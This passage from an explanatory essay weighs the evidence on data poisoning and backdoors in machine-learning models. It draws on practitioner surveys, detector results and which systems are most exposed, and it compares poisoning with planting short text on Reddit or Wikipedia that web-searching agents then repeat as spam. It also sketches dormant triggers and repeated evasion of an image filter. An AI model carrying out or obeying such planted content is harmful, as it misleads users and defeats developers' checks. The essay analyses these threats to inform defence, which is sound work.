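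The memorandum also claims that many detectors do little better than chance when less than 1% of the data is poisoned. It says studies "repeatedly show" this, but the footnote cites a single preprint about models that write code. Results for image classifiers vary much more, with some filters removing nearly every poisoned example in one attack and almost none in another.

Practitioners don't seem to know how likely they would be to notice an attack either. When Grosse and colleagues asked about this in their survey, on a scale from 1 to 100, the answers centred on 50 and varied so widely that the researchers judged them too uninformative to analyse.

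Another concern is dormant backdoors, which Hershkovitz describes as staying inactive for months or years until a particular condition occurs, such as a pattern on military vehicles that appears only in wartime. Routine tests would be unlikely to include that pattern. The experiments on backdoors make this a reasonable worry, but a backdoor that has never been triggered has not yet done any harm. Dormant backdoors are therefore a reason to prepare for future attacks, but they provide little evidence of how much damage past attacks have done.

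### What practitioners have encountered

An earlier survey by Grosse and colleagues did report cases of poisoning in industry. These reports deserve some weight, because companies have good reasons not to publicise attacks. But survey answers can rarely establish all four parts of a confirmed case. A respondent who found suspicious examples in a dataset may not know whether an attacker put them there, and may have removed them before training.

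Researchers may have found so few incidents because outsiders rarely have the access they need. To plant and trigger a backdoor directly, an attacker must have access to both the training data and the finished system's inputs, and only 4.7% of respondents to the later survey said that outsiders had both. By contrast, 34.6% described systems that outsiders could try to fool with altered inputs, without any access to the model itself. The 4.7% figure leaves out attackers who plant data on public websites, so it understates the risk from someone like the knife seller.

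Companies whose staff knew more about AI security were no more likely to restrict access to their data or models. Companies with more experience using AI took somewhat less of their training data from public sources, but the correlation was weak ($-0.24$).

### Cheaper ways to get the same result

Attackers will choose poisoning only if it serves them better than the alternatives. Tramèr, who worked on the web-dataset study, suggested to IEEE Spectrum that the incentive to poison models may not yet have been large enough. He expected advertising to change that, because companies would gain from models that favour their products.

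When DFRLab gave Llama the names of certain companies, the model supplied phone numbers and web addresses from their press releases. DFRLab doesn't suggest that these details were false, but an advertiser could spread false ones the same way.

For now, advertisers can get faster results through retrieval. Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov of Cornell University studied AI agents that search the web and write reports. According to Forsal.pl, they found that 13 words on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could be enough to make an agent repeat spam or a scam fairly consistently. The words worked best when they closely resembled the user's question. Krytyka Polityczna reports that user-written pages appeared in answers to about half of the queries in the study and made up almost a quarter of the citations. Even a comment at the end of an old discussion could work, including a downvoted one.

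An attacker trying to poison pretraining data through comments would have to post thousands of them, then wait months for a new model without knowing whether any were included in the training data. If a chatbot retrieves comments when it answers, the attacker can post one, check the chatbot's answer the next day and revise the wording.

The knife seller also has an easier option, which is to alter the listing photograph itself. Suppose each altered version has a 5% chance of getting past the marketplace's software, independently of the others. After 50 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

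$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 92\%.$$

The 5% figure is invented, and real attempts would not be fully independent. The marketplace could also suspend the account after a few failures. Still, the seller learns the result of each attempt almost immediately and needs no influence over training.

Poisoning could be worth the extra effort because it can affect models that never search the web, and its effects may last longer. A developer can stop a chatbot from retrieving a false page by blocking the website, but this does nothing to a model that has already learned from the page. Further training on clean data has greatly weakened some backdoors in experiments, so DFRLab goes too far in arguing that the only remedy for poisoned training data is to retrain the whole model. Poisoning can also make a model behave normally until a trigger appears, which a false web page can't easily do.

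### Which systems are most exposed?

The easiest targets are systems that frequently retrain on material from their users with little checking, such as a spam filter that learns from the messages people report. Tay may have been another example. The attacker can supply data directly, see the effect within hours or days, and try again. A developer can limit the damage by keeping earlier versions of the model and testing each new one against them, because restoring the previous day's version takes much less work than retraining a large language model.

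Activists who try to poison OpenAI's or Google's models could do more damage to a university or small company that trains on the same web archive. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". DFRLab expects poisoning to be a worse problem for smaller developers and for models with public weights, because their makers rely more on public data and are less likely to filter it carefully.

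The marketplace is somewhere in between. If it retrains every week on new listings, the knife seller gets regular chances to add pictures and see whether the software has changed. Honest labelling by staff makes each attempt harder, and the marketplace could delay using pictures from new accounts until it has checked them. If the software labelled new listings itself, one of its mistakes could become training data for the next version.
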